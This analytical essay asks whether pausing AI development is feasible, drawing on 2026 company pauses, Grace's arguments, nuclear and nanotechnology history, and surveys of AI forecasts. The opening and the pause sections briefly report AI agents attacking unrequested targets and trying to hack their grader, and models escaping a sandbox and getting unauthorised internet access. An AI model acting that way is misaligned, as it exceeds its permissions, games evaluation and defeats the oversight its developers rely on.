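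Recent incidents show that developers can't yet reliably prevent AI agents from taking harmful actions nobody asked for. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the system grading them. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own. These incidents are evidence about the methods developers were using in 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether a better method exists. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. Researchers will have that time only if somebody slows development down.

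### Unequal standards for slowing AI down

In 2022 many people who worried about AI thought that slowing it down was out of the question. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) satirises their reasoning in an imaginary conversation. Some people propose to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, since the task is important and they are very clever. They give up after fifteen years. When somebody suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, they reply that it would be delusional to think they could coordinate so many people.

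Katja Grace, an AI researcher, had no strong view at the time on whether anyone should try to slow AI. She complained that people held alignment and slowing AI to "such different standards of ambition". They took the importance of alignment as a reason to attempt it however hard it looked, but they wouldn't consider slowing AI, which might have been just as important, until they knew it was feasible.

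A difference in standards could be reasonable if a small team might solve alignment, while a slowdown would need the cooperation of many governments. Grace thought it far from obvious that slowing AI down was much harder. She also listed motives that might have discouraged people from considering it. If advanced AI could greatly extend human life, a delay might mean that people alive today die just before it arrives. Some people who are grateful for technology hate to sound like its enemies, and others dislike getting in the way of someone else's project. These motives could make people quick to agree that a slowdown would fail, though they aren't evidence that it would. Grace was reporting her impression of conversations around her, which she said might be unrepresentative.

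She also suspected that people tend to treat any force, however small, as overwhelming. They call a regulation worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project, and they treat a delay that can't last for ever as no delay at all. Yet a five-year delay would be very useful to someone who needs three years to finish her safety research.

Grace disputed the idea that technologies are inevitable by pointing to valuable ones that people have held back. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement among them. She also pointed out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affects bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. That delay came from neglect rather than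 restraint, so it shows only that economic pressure can be weaker than people suppose. None of these cases involved several rich companies racing to build the same thing.

Coordination also doesn't always need a treaty. As Grace says, the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because hardly anyone would gain by eating it. If AI developers became convinced that a certain system would kill them, they would need little persuading not to build it. But the danger wouldn't stop a developer who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster and a fortune to be made otherwise.

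In a comment on Grace's essay, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage objected that many of her arguments were about whether AI policy in general is feasible and valuable. He would define slowing AI as reducing how fast AI systems' capabilities improve. Grace also counts moving researchers from dangerous work to safer work, which one company can do quickly. So they could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether slowing AI is feasible.

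Some people who had worked on alignment did change their priorities. MIRI (2024) expected that, from then on, policy and communications would matter more in its work than research.

### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It did so after an unreleased model escaped from the sandbox meant to contain it. On 12 September Amodei published the first of his two essays. His two reasons for slowing down were AI's growing role in building its successors and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. He called his aim "pacing the frontier", linking to the letter of that name, and said that it did not mean halting training.

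Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to letting evaluators in on these terms. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

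Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning powerful ones. On his account, a delay would do more good now.

President Trump dismissed the warnings, telling reporters that people were bringing up "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). His administration did take some steps later in the autumn. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators, and that the United States set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may help the two governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't require either of them to slow down.

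OpenAI stopped work again in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic followed in November by delaying pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company moved this stage of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that no incident had prompted it.

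Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants a law requiring an initial wait of 60 to 90 days and presents his company's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. If dangerous capabilities are six model generations away, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to 84 days. Whether that is enough depends on what researchers could learn in that time, and nobody has shown that it is.

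### From six weeks to a lasting pause

The pauses are evidence against the claim that competition prevents a leading company from holding back at all. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when it had new investors to please. A company that says competition prevents it from waiting six weeks now has to explain why its rivals were able to.

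They are much weaker evidence about whether a pause could last. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead still has about half of it after waiting six weeks. If it waited two years and nobody joined it, it would be far behind. So a company that is willing to delay for six weeks may still refuse to stop for two years.

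Anthropic also chose what to stop and when. It continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the delay, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains. The summer and autumn pauses did not stop new models from appearing either. In the week Anthropic went public, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* listed recent releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

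A lasting pause would need many parties to comply for a long time. Suppose it depends on five governments and companies, each with an independent 0.95 chance of complying in any year. The chance that all five comply for one year is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. For five years it is 0.95²⁵, or about 0.28. In practice the chances would not be independent. Regular inspections might make everyone more likely to comply, while the discovery of one secret project might lead everyone else to leave. The companies' pauses were too short to show whether either would happen.

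Amodei expects some international agreements to be much easier than others. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. He thinks it would be harder to get rival countries to test models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI systems that improve themselves. He argues that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". If so, a modest speed limit may be feasible even if a complete halt is not.

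Amodei continues to call stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. The benefits and the prospect of safety bear on whether a pause is desirable. The worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause they don't join, and it doesn't show that they could never join one. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. If he wouldn't, the difficulty of arranging one is not his real objection.

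Grace now answers that question much more firmly than she did in 2022. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she holds that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. She doubts that a stop would last for a very long time, since people are unlikely to forget about something so useful. If she is right, society would lose years of benefits from an unnecessary pause, but not all of them. This makes a pause more attractive but no easier to arrange.

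Whether a pause is feasible also depends on who is trying. A single company can't bring one about, just as neither fishing company could save the fish alone. The American and Chinese governments together might be able to, with the cooperation of the few other countries that could build such systems. Trump's refusal makes an agreement less likely, but it isn't evidence that the two governments would fail if both tried. If each government called a pause infeasible because the other was unwilling, and neither had made an offer, they would be using infeasibility as an excuse.

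### Preparing for a pause that may not come

The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but doubts that it will happen. In *Against SURA* (2026) he criticises people who tell careful companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, and who tell those companies' employees to quit. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, many steps that make a global pause more likely also make survival less likely if there is no pause. If the most careful researchers all resign and the race goes on, less careful people will build the systems. As with the search in avalanche country, someone who assumed that the effort would succeed would overlook the consequences of failure.

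Alexander's fallback is for the more careful companies to stay ahead of the others and use their lead to work on safety. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that this is in practice the same as a much more domineering plan that he quotes from an American tech entrepreneur. Under both plans, people who think of themselves as the good side hurry to build powerful AI before the bad side can. A company's preparations for a race can also affect whether there is one, whereas the rescue team's plans had no effect on whether the hiker was alive. Suppose the chance of a global pause is 0.3 if the leading companies hold back and 0.1 if they race as a fallback. A company that uses 0.1 for both options will undervalue holding back, because the 0.1 is partly a result of its own decision to race.

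An attempt can be planned so that it does less damage if it fails. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its work on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. It would then lose some of its lead but keep its researchers. It would also learn something about whether its rivals are willing to stop, which they can't show while everyone is racing. Irving admits that the evidence would be ambiguous, since a rival might announce a pause and continue in secret, or slow down for reasons of its own. He doubts that companies are good at acting on such evidence.

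The companies already have trouble knowing what their rivals are doing. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies follow comparable standards. Embedded evaluators could help, and experience with them is some of the most useful evidence so far about whether anyone could verify a lasting pause. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, because full access is costly and the companies have trade secrets to protect. Those evaluators were invited and came from the same country, whereas inspectors from a rival power would have to check companies and governments that trust them much less.

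## How did scientists judge earlier technologies that they feared or wanted?

Nobody yet knows whether governments could bring about a lasting pause in AI, so we can't check whether hopes or fears are distorting people's judgements about it. Judgements about older technologies are easier to check, because we can compare what scientists wrote at the time with what happened later. Some scientists badly wanted or feared atomic energy, the hydrogen bomb and molecular assemblers, which are imagined machines that would build things by positioning molecules.

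Three cases can't show how often hopes and fears mislead scientists, especially since famous cases are not a random sample. Suppose scientists dismiss 100 inventions as impossible and are wrong about 10. If people remember 8 of the 10 mistakes but only 2 of the 90 correct dismissals, 80 per cent of the dismissals they remember will be mistakes. Motives are also hard to establish, since scientists seldom write that they doubt something because they dread it. Turing could only guess at the motives of people who raised what he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection.

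### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. He had discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split atoms the year before by firing protons at them. Atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki less than twelve years later, and people now often cite the remark as a great scientist's blunder.

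Europhysics News (2011) quotes a short version of the remark that leaves out important qualifications. The quotation collection *Ernest Rutherford* has a longer version from a Canadian newspaper of October 1933. In it, Rutherford grants that these processes may yield a great deal of energy, but says "we cannot hope to obtain energy for practical use in this way". He adds that the knowledge may be of practical value some day, though "there is no indication of it yet".

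Other people's hopes help to explain why Rutherford said this. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes a newspaper that claimed, on Rutherford's authority, that splitting the atom might transform civilisation and multiply the available electrical power by 160. A proton that hits a nucleus can release far more energy than it carried, but nearly all the protons miss. If one proton in a hundred million hits, and each hit releases 160 times the energy of one proton, the experimenter gets back less than two millionths of the energy put into the beam.

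So Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing. Europhysics News agrees that his remark was true of a single reaction, and says that a chain reaction was needed to change the situation. On Lawford-Smith's definition, feasibility depends on the best available action, and in September 1933 nobody had published a better one. People who quote Rutherford without the words "in this way" make his claim seem to cover every method.

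Rutherford also feared that people might release the energy in the nucleus before they had learned to live in peace, according to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*. The civil servant Maurice Hankey recalled Rutherford telling him privately that this research might one day matter to Britain's defence. In *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* (2011), the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford was well aware of the possibilities.

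If that is right, Rutherford was afraid because he thought somebody might release atomic energy, so fear did not convince him that it was impossible. The inefficiency of the proton beam is enough to explain what he said in public, though he may have sounded more dismissive than he felt, perhaps to discourage people from trying.

### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about Rutherford's speech in the Times. He later recalled that experts who said something couldn't be done had always irritated him. While walking in London soon afterwards, he thought of using neutrons, which have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, one reaction would cause two, those two would cause four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number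 of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's cities, and he both wanted and feared a chain reaction. He applied for a patent on it in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know of an element that would sustain the reaction. After years of discouraging results, he wrote to the Admiralty in December 1938 that it might as well withdraw the patent.

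Szilard had not yet heard that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, had found barium after firing neutrons at uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting, a process they called fission. When Szilard learned of this, he told the Admiralty to ignore his letter. His hopes and fears had presumably changed little in those weeks, but he had new evidence. Irritation with Rutherford may have led him to the idea, but he seems to have based his confidence in it on experiments.

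In early 1939, by Szilard's account, the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and explained that he meant about ten per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Rabi didn't dispute the figure, but thought the stakes made it high enough to act on. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean preparing for it.

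### The committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The US Atomic Energy Commission then asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "super". Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, chaired the committee. In October the General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that the super would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Once designers solved the problem of ignition, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, which was cheap.

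No member of the committee would endorse the hydrogen bomb project. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote in an annex that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. In another annex, Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Yet the committee's report gave better than even odds that an "imaginative and concerted attack" would produce a working bomb within five years. This is a judgement of feasibility, because it gives the chance of success if people make a serious attempt. The committee reached it despite a dread that might well have made the bomb seem impossible, if dread has that effect.

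People who wanted the bomb gave similar odds. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged Truman to develop it at the highest priority and called it feasible, which he defined as "better than a 50-50 chance". A paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* also uses a better than even chance as a technical premise, and gives a development time of at least three years. The estimates are probably not independent, since these two may be based on the committee's figure, but people who disagreed about whether to build the bomb could still agree on how likely it was to work.

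This one case shows that people can oppose a technology and still say candidly that it will probably work. It doesn't show how common such candour is, and dislike may still have affected the committee's choice of words. The annex by Oppenheimer and five others says that it is "by no means certain that the weapon can be developed at all". If the chance of success was 0.55, both this statement and Strauss's claim that the bomb was feasible were true, but the opponents emphasised the chance of failure and Strauss the chance of success.

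About a week before the committee met, Oppenheimer wrote to James Conant, another member, that he wasn't sure "the miserable thing will work". He expressed both dislike and doubt, but we can't tell from the letter whether either caused the other. Critics later accused the committee, and Oppenheimer in particular, of making the bomb's prospects look worse than they were. But the committee had put the odds of success above a half, which makes the accusation less plausible.

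The members' values did affect whether they wanted to find out if the weapon would work. The General Advisory Committee thought that only building and testing it, not further theory, could settle the question. The majority wrote that mankind would be better off without "a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon" until world opinion changed. This reason for not running the test implies nothing about how it would turn out.

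### From a doubtful design to a "sweet" one

Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950, but at first its prospects got worse. In August, Los Alamos, the laboratory designing it, said it was "still impossible to say" whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible (Los Alamos, 1950). The main question was whether a cylinder of deuterium lit at one end would keep burning along its length.

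New calculations suggested that the design for the hydrogen bomb needed much more tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, than the physicist Edward Teller had estimated. Teller had wanted to build the bomb since the Second World War, and this may have made him too hopeful. But early estimates in a difficult calculation can easily be wrong even when the person making them doesn't want a particular result.

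In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better design, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses the fuel before it ignites. The United States tested it in November 1952, well within the committee's five years, and the explosion released several hundred times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. We can't tell from one success whether the right odds in 1949 were 0.55 or 0.9. The success also depended on an idea that nobody had had in 1949, though the committee had allowed for new ideas by assuming an "imaginative" attack on the problem. Teller's eagerness also helped, because it kept him looking for a design after the old one ran into trouble. In that respect he resembles James's eager investigator, though his fear of being deceived was perhaps not as strong as his eagerness.

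In 1954 Oppenheimer had to defend his security clearance, partly against a charge that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb by claiming it wasn't feasible. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), he says the objection was "that we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". He had a strong motive to say so, but the 1949 report supports his account.

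Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes Oppenheimer as saying that the committee's opposition was not unqualified and permanent. But when the lawyer reminded him that the report said a super bomb should never be produced, he conceded that the annex had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash programme.

Oppenheimer also said at the hearing that the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing", so people could argue that they didn't want the bomb even if they could have it. He called the 1951 design "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He said that when people see something technically sweet, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

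If he was right, the feasibility of the bomb affected how much people wanted it, or at least how willing they were to oppose it. Some of this was reasonable. If American physicists could find the design, Soviet physicists might too, which made it riskier for the United States to hold back. But the objection that the bomb would kill vast numbers of civilians still applied to the new design, and elegant physics was not a reason to build it.

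Hope may have affected the committee's judgement about prevention more than its judgement about the bomb. All the members hoped that "by one means or another" the world could avoid these weapons. The majority wanted to set an example of restraint. Fermi and Rabi suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge, and thought existing methods would probably detect a test by any country that broke it.

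Oppenheimer told the Atomic Energy Commission hearing that he had believed Soviet work was largely imitative, so it made sense for the United States not to set the pace. By 1954 he thought that stopping the Russians had probably been "wholly beyond our power". Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb by 1948. The committee may have concluded that the hydrogen bomb could be prevented because it believed the bomb had to be, but Oppenheimer also had a reason for his view, since the first Soviet atomic bomb closely copied an American one.

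### Drexler, Smalley and the frightened children

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler predicted that molecular assemblers would one day build almost anything with atomic precision, including copies of themselves. He thought they could bring enormous benefits but could also threaten life on Earth. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought such machines were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued about whether they could be built.

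Smalley originally objected that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. Because the fingers would be made of atoms themselves, too few would fit around a reaction, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right positions, and the atoms in each molecule would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, work without fingers.

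Smalley agreed that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but said that they work only in water and can't make steel or a silicon crystal. An assembler that worked like them would have the same limits. If it worked without water, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices, rather than a liquid, would bring the molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart.

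Smalley accepted that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but said they would usually react in the wrong way. Molecules have to follow a particular path as their many atoms rearrange, and he doubted that pushing them together could control that path. He thought Drexler's method could reliably make very few products. This is his most serious objection, because it applies to what Drexler actually proposed.

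At the end of his last letter, Smalley described reading the best 30 of several hundred essays by Texas schoolchildren. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children", and promised that there would be no such monster. If his chemistry was right, he had a good reason to reassure the children, but their fear had no bearing on whether it was right.

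Drexler accused Smalley of trying to calm the public with "false claims of impossibility". Smalley had a motive, since he had campaigned for nanotechnology research and thought that frightening stories threatened public support for it. But he also wrote that Drexler's book had fascinated him in 1991 and prompted his own work in the field. The letters don't show whether he changed his mind because of the chemistry, the politics or both.

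Drexler had motives too, having worked on the idea for years. He called the belief that assemblers were infeasible a "dangerous illusion", and wrote that failing to develop them would amount to unilateral disarmament. That would be a reason to find out whether assemblers could work, but, like the children's fears, it isn't evidence about whether they could.

Some of Smalley's chemical claims were too strong. Researchers had shown in the 1980s that certain enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water. In 2003 a group in Osaka used a microscope tip to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back, so mechanical positioning can control at least some simple reactions. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) reprints a letter in which Drexler said he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions, but that none would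 endorse the claim that water is essential. Drexler was hardly neutral, and he had co-founded the institute.

The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas, but that the exchange hadn't settled the matter and the two men seemed to be talking past each other. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what range of reactions such systems could perform or how often they would make mistakes, and it recommended experiments to find out. So Smalley's doubt about the length of Drexler's list was still reasonable, but he had not shown that assemblers were impossible.

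Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help to fight poverty, clean up the environment and extend human life. Nobody has yet built the kind of factory that Drexler described. This counts against Kurzweil's date, but it is weaker evidence that assemblers are impossible, because nobody has tried to build them with an effort comparable to the hydrogen bomb programme. Drexler complained in 2003 that the belief that assemblers were infeasible was holding back research. If he was right, that research might have tested the belief.

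## Do hopes and fears shape forecasts of AI capabilities?

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things AI might do or be within ten years, from carrying out medical diagnoses to destroying humanity. Experts who rated these developments more positively also rated them as more likely, but there was hardly any connection between the two ratings among the public.

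### Comparing people and comparing statements

Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements. For each one, they judged whether the development would happen within ten years and whether it would be positive or negative if it did. Brauner and colleagues converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to +100. A score of +25 for likelihood means people leaned towards "will happen", not that they gave it a 25 per cent chance.

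They compared people by averaging each person's ratings and checking whether those who rated value higher also rated likelihood higher. They compared statements by averaging everyone's ratings of each one and checking whether the better-liked statements also seemed more likely. Both comparisons used a correlation, which is 0 when two things have no linear connection and 1 when they rise together perfectly.

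| What they compared | Experts (95% confidence interval) | Public (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.39 (0.23 to 0.54) | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Statements | 0.27 (0.04 to 0.48) | 0.05 (−0.18 to 0.28) |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other. That share is about 15 per cent for the experts (0.39²) and well under 1 per cent for the public. The difference between experts and public is clear when we compare people, but when we compare statements, the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

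Neither comparison quite tests for desirability bias. A cheerful expert might rate everything as both good and likely without favouring the statements she likes best. Comparing each person's 15 answers with one another would be a better test, and anyone could do it because the data are public. Even that test would be imperfect, because the evidence for the 15 statements is not equally strong.

The individual statements show how hard the pattern is to interpret. The experts rated criminal misuse of AI as both the most likely development (+91) and the worst (−92). They rated AI destroying humanity as almost as bad (−81) but very unlikely (−76). They probably expected criminal misuse because they had evidence that it already happens, but their ratings of it could also be read as fearful thinking, and their ratings of AI destroying humanity as wishful thinking.

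### What the public's low correlation may hide

Hopes and fears are both connected with what the public expects. People who saw more risk in AI rated the developments as more likely (a correlation of 0.21), and so did people who saw more benefit (0.14). Since risk lowers the value people give to AI and benefit raises it, the two patterns nearly cancel out when value is compared with likelihood. One simple explanation is that people who think AI is powerful expect it to do more, both good and bad.

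Other results for the public suggest that feelings about AI have limited influence on expectations. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), which used the same 1,100 people, found that older people saw more risk and less benefit in AI, while the reverse was true of people readier to adopt new technology. But neither age nor readiness had a detectable link with how likely people thought the developments were. If dread strongly raised or lowered expectations, we would expect older and younger people's forecasts to differ.

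Experts and the public also disagreed about how likely some developments were, even when they disliked them about equally. Both rated humans losing control of AI as very bad (−51 for experts and −46 for the public), but the public leaned towards expecting it (+18) while the experts leaned against (−24). The public was also slightly more confident than the experts that AI would drive cars independently (+69 against +60), although the experts liked the idea far more (+50 against +4). Something other than desire must account for most of the disagreement in these cases.

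### Why hopeful experts might expect more

Desire is one possible explanation for the experts' correlation of 0.39, but there are others, as there were for Roosevelt's supporters. An expert who has seen a system read scans accurately has reason both to expect AI to make diagnoses and to welcome it. Another expert may be enthusiastic about AI in general and so rate everything about it more highly, much as in the affect heuristic. An expert may also have expected a development first and then come to accept it.

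The correlation could reflect good forecasting, since researchers presumably put more effort into developments they want. If more money and effort go into medical AI than into AI that makes people lonely, an expert who knows this can judge the welcome development more likely without wishful thinking.

Career choice is another possible explanation, since people who expect a lot from AI, or like it, are more likely to become AI researchers. This helps explain why the experts had higher averages than the public for both likelihood (+25 against +13) and value (−4 against −20). It less obviously explains the correlation among the experts.

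Imagine 100 students, of whom 25 expect a lot from AI and like it, 25 expect a lot but dislike it, 25 expect little but like it, and 25 expect little and dislike it. Among them, liking AI is uncorrelated with expecting a lot from it. If all but the last group go into AI research, half of the new researchers who like AI will expect a lot from it, compared with all of those who dislike it. These career choices would produce a negative correlation, not a positive one.

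A positive correlation could still arise if experts who are more involved in the field both like AI more and expect more of it. Of the 119 experts, 11 claimed only basic knowledge of AI and 9 called themselves recognised authorities. Recruitment may also matter, because Brauner and colleagues wrote to about 450 researchers, starting with their own contacts, and encouraged them to pass the invitation on. They acknowledge that their study doesn't capture the motives behind people's ratings.

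### Selection among AI forecasters

A group's forecasts can be too early even if none of its members reasons badly. Suppose half of 1,000 students expect human-level AI in 20 years and the other half expect it in 60, so the average is 40. If 20 per cent of the first half become AI researchers but only 5 per cent of the second half do, 100 researchers will expect it in 20 years and 25 will expect it in 60. A survey of only the researchers would then give an average of 28 years, 12 years earlier than the students' average, even though nobody has changed their mind.

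The research group AI Impacts made this argument in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an early analysis of published predictions. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) typically expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. Those other researchers in turn expected it sooner than people outside the field, while futurists were slightly more optimistic than the AGI researchers.

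The collection included statements made since 2000 by only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others. AI Impacts also grants that expertise could explain the differences, since AGI researchers may know something about AGI that others don't. If so, moving their forecasts two decades later to correct for selection would make them less accurate. Wishful thinking could also contribute, as could the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

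An "optimistic" forecast here is one that expects AI soon, whether or not the forecaster thinks it will be good. People who fear that AI will arrive within ten years have a much stronger reason to work on making it safe than people who expect it in a century. Researchers who worry about AI may therefore expect it earlier than most people do, even if fear hasn't affected their reasoning. So an early average forecast is no evidence that the group wants AI to come soon.

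### Do people who think more about AI expect worse outcomes?

Selection could affect forecasts of AI's consequences as well as of its arrival. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" would be for humanity in the long run, if it existed. They defined this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

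Among respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 41 per cent gave an extremely good outcome a probability above 10 per cent, compared with 68 per cent of those who had thought about them little. Seventy-one per cent of the first group and 34 per cent of the second gave an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, a probability above 10 per cent. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a subject may improve people's predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are already worried.

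These percentages may be unreliable, because they conflict with the medians in the same appendix. The median probability of an extremely good outcome is 15 per cent among those who had thought more and 10 per cent among those who had thought less. A median of 15 per cent means that at least half of the first group gave more than 10 per cent, so the share who did can't be 41 per cent. For extremely bad outcomes the median is 5 per cent in both groups, so it can't be true that 71 per cent of one group gave more than 10 per cent. Unless the two comparisons divided the respondents differently, at least one contains a mistake.

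Answers to a separate question about AI causing human extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, are easier to reconcile with the rest. The median answer was 9 per cent among people who had thought more about the matter and 5 per cent among those who had thought less. The difference is in the same direction as in the disputed figures, but much smaller.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, similarly found that the experts least concerned about AI safety were also the least familiar with its main ideas. Only 21 per cent of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation.

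Some experts may have become more concerned by reading the arguments, or may have read them because they were already concerned. Field also found that the experts tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. An expert who expects AI to remain a tool has less to fear, so experts' fear may result from what they expect AI to be able to do, rather than cause those expectations.

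Grace and colleagues tried to avoid attracting only enthusiasts or worriers by describing the survey vaguely in the invitation and offering to pay people for answering. About 15 per cent of the researchers they contacted responded. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. These precautions can reduce bias in who chose to answer, but not in who chose to become an AI researcher years earlier.

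### Do forecasters expect AI before they die?

Some people hope that advanced AI will cure ageing, but they would benefit only if it arrived before they died. Sceptics have long suspected that such people choose their forecast dates to fit this hope. If so, their forecasts should cluster shortly before the end of their life expectancy. A 30-year-old would predict AI in about fifty years, and a 60-year-old in about twenty.

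A forecast that AI will arrive within the forecaster's lifetime is weak evidence that hope shaped it. Most people of 40 live for more than twenty years, so a healthy 40-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years places it within his lifetime whether or not he hopes to benefit. Predicted dates that cluster near the end of forecasters' expected lives would be better evidence, since it is hard to see why the evidence about AI should depend on when the forecaster was born.

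In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 dated predictions and didn't find it. Forecasts most often put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, whoever made them. The two also found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had failed. The similarity between experts and non-experts fits poorly with the two-decade gap that AI Impacts reports, and suggests that comparisons between such small groups depend a good deal on who counts as an expert.

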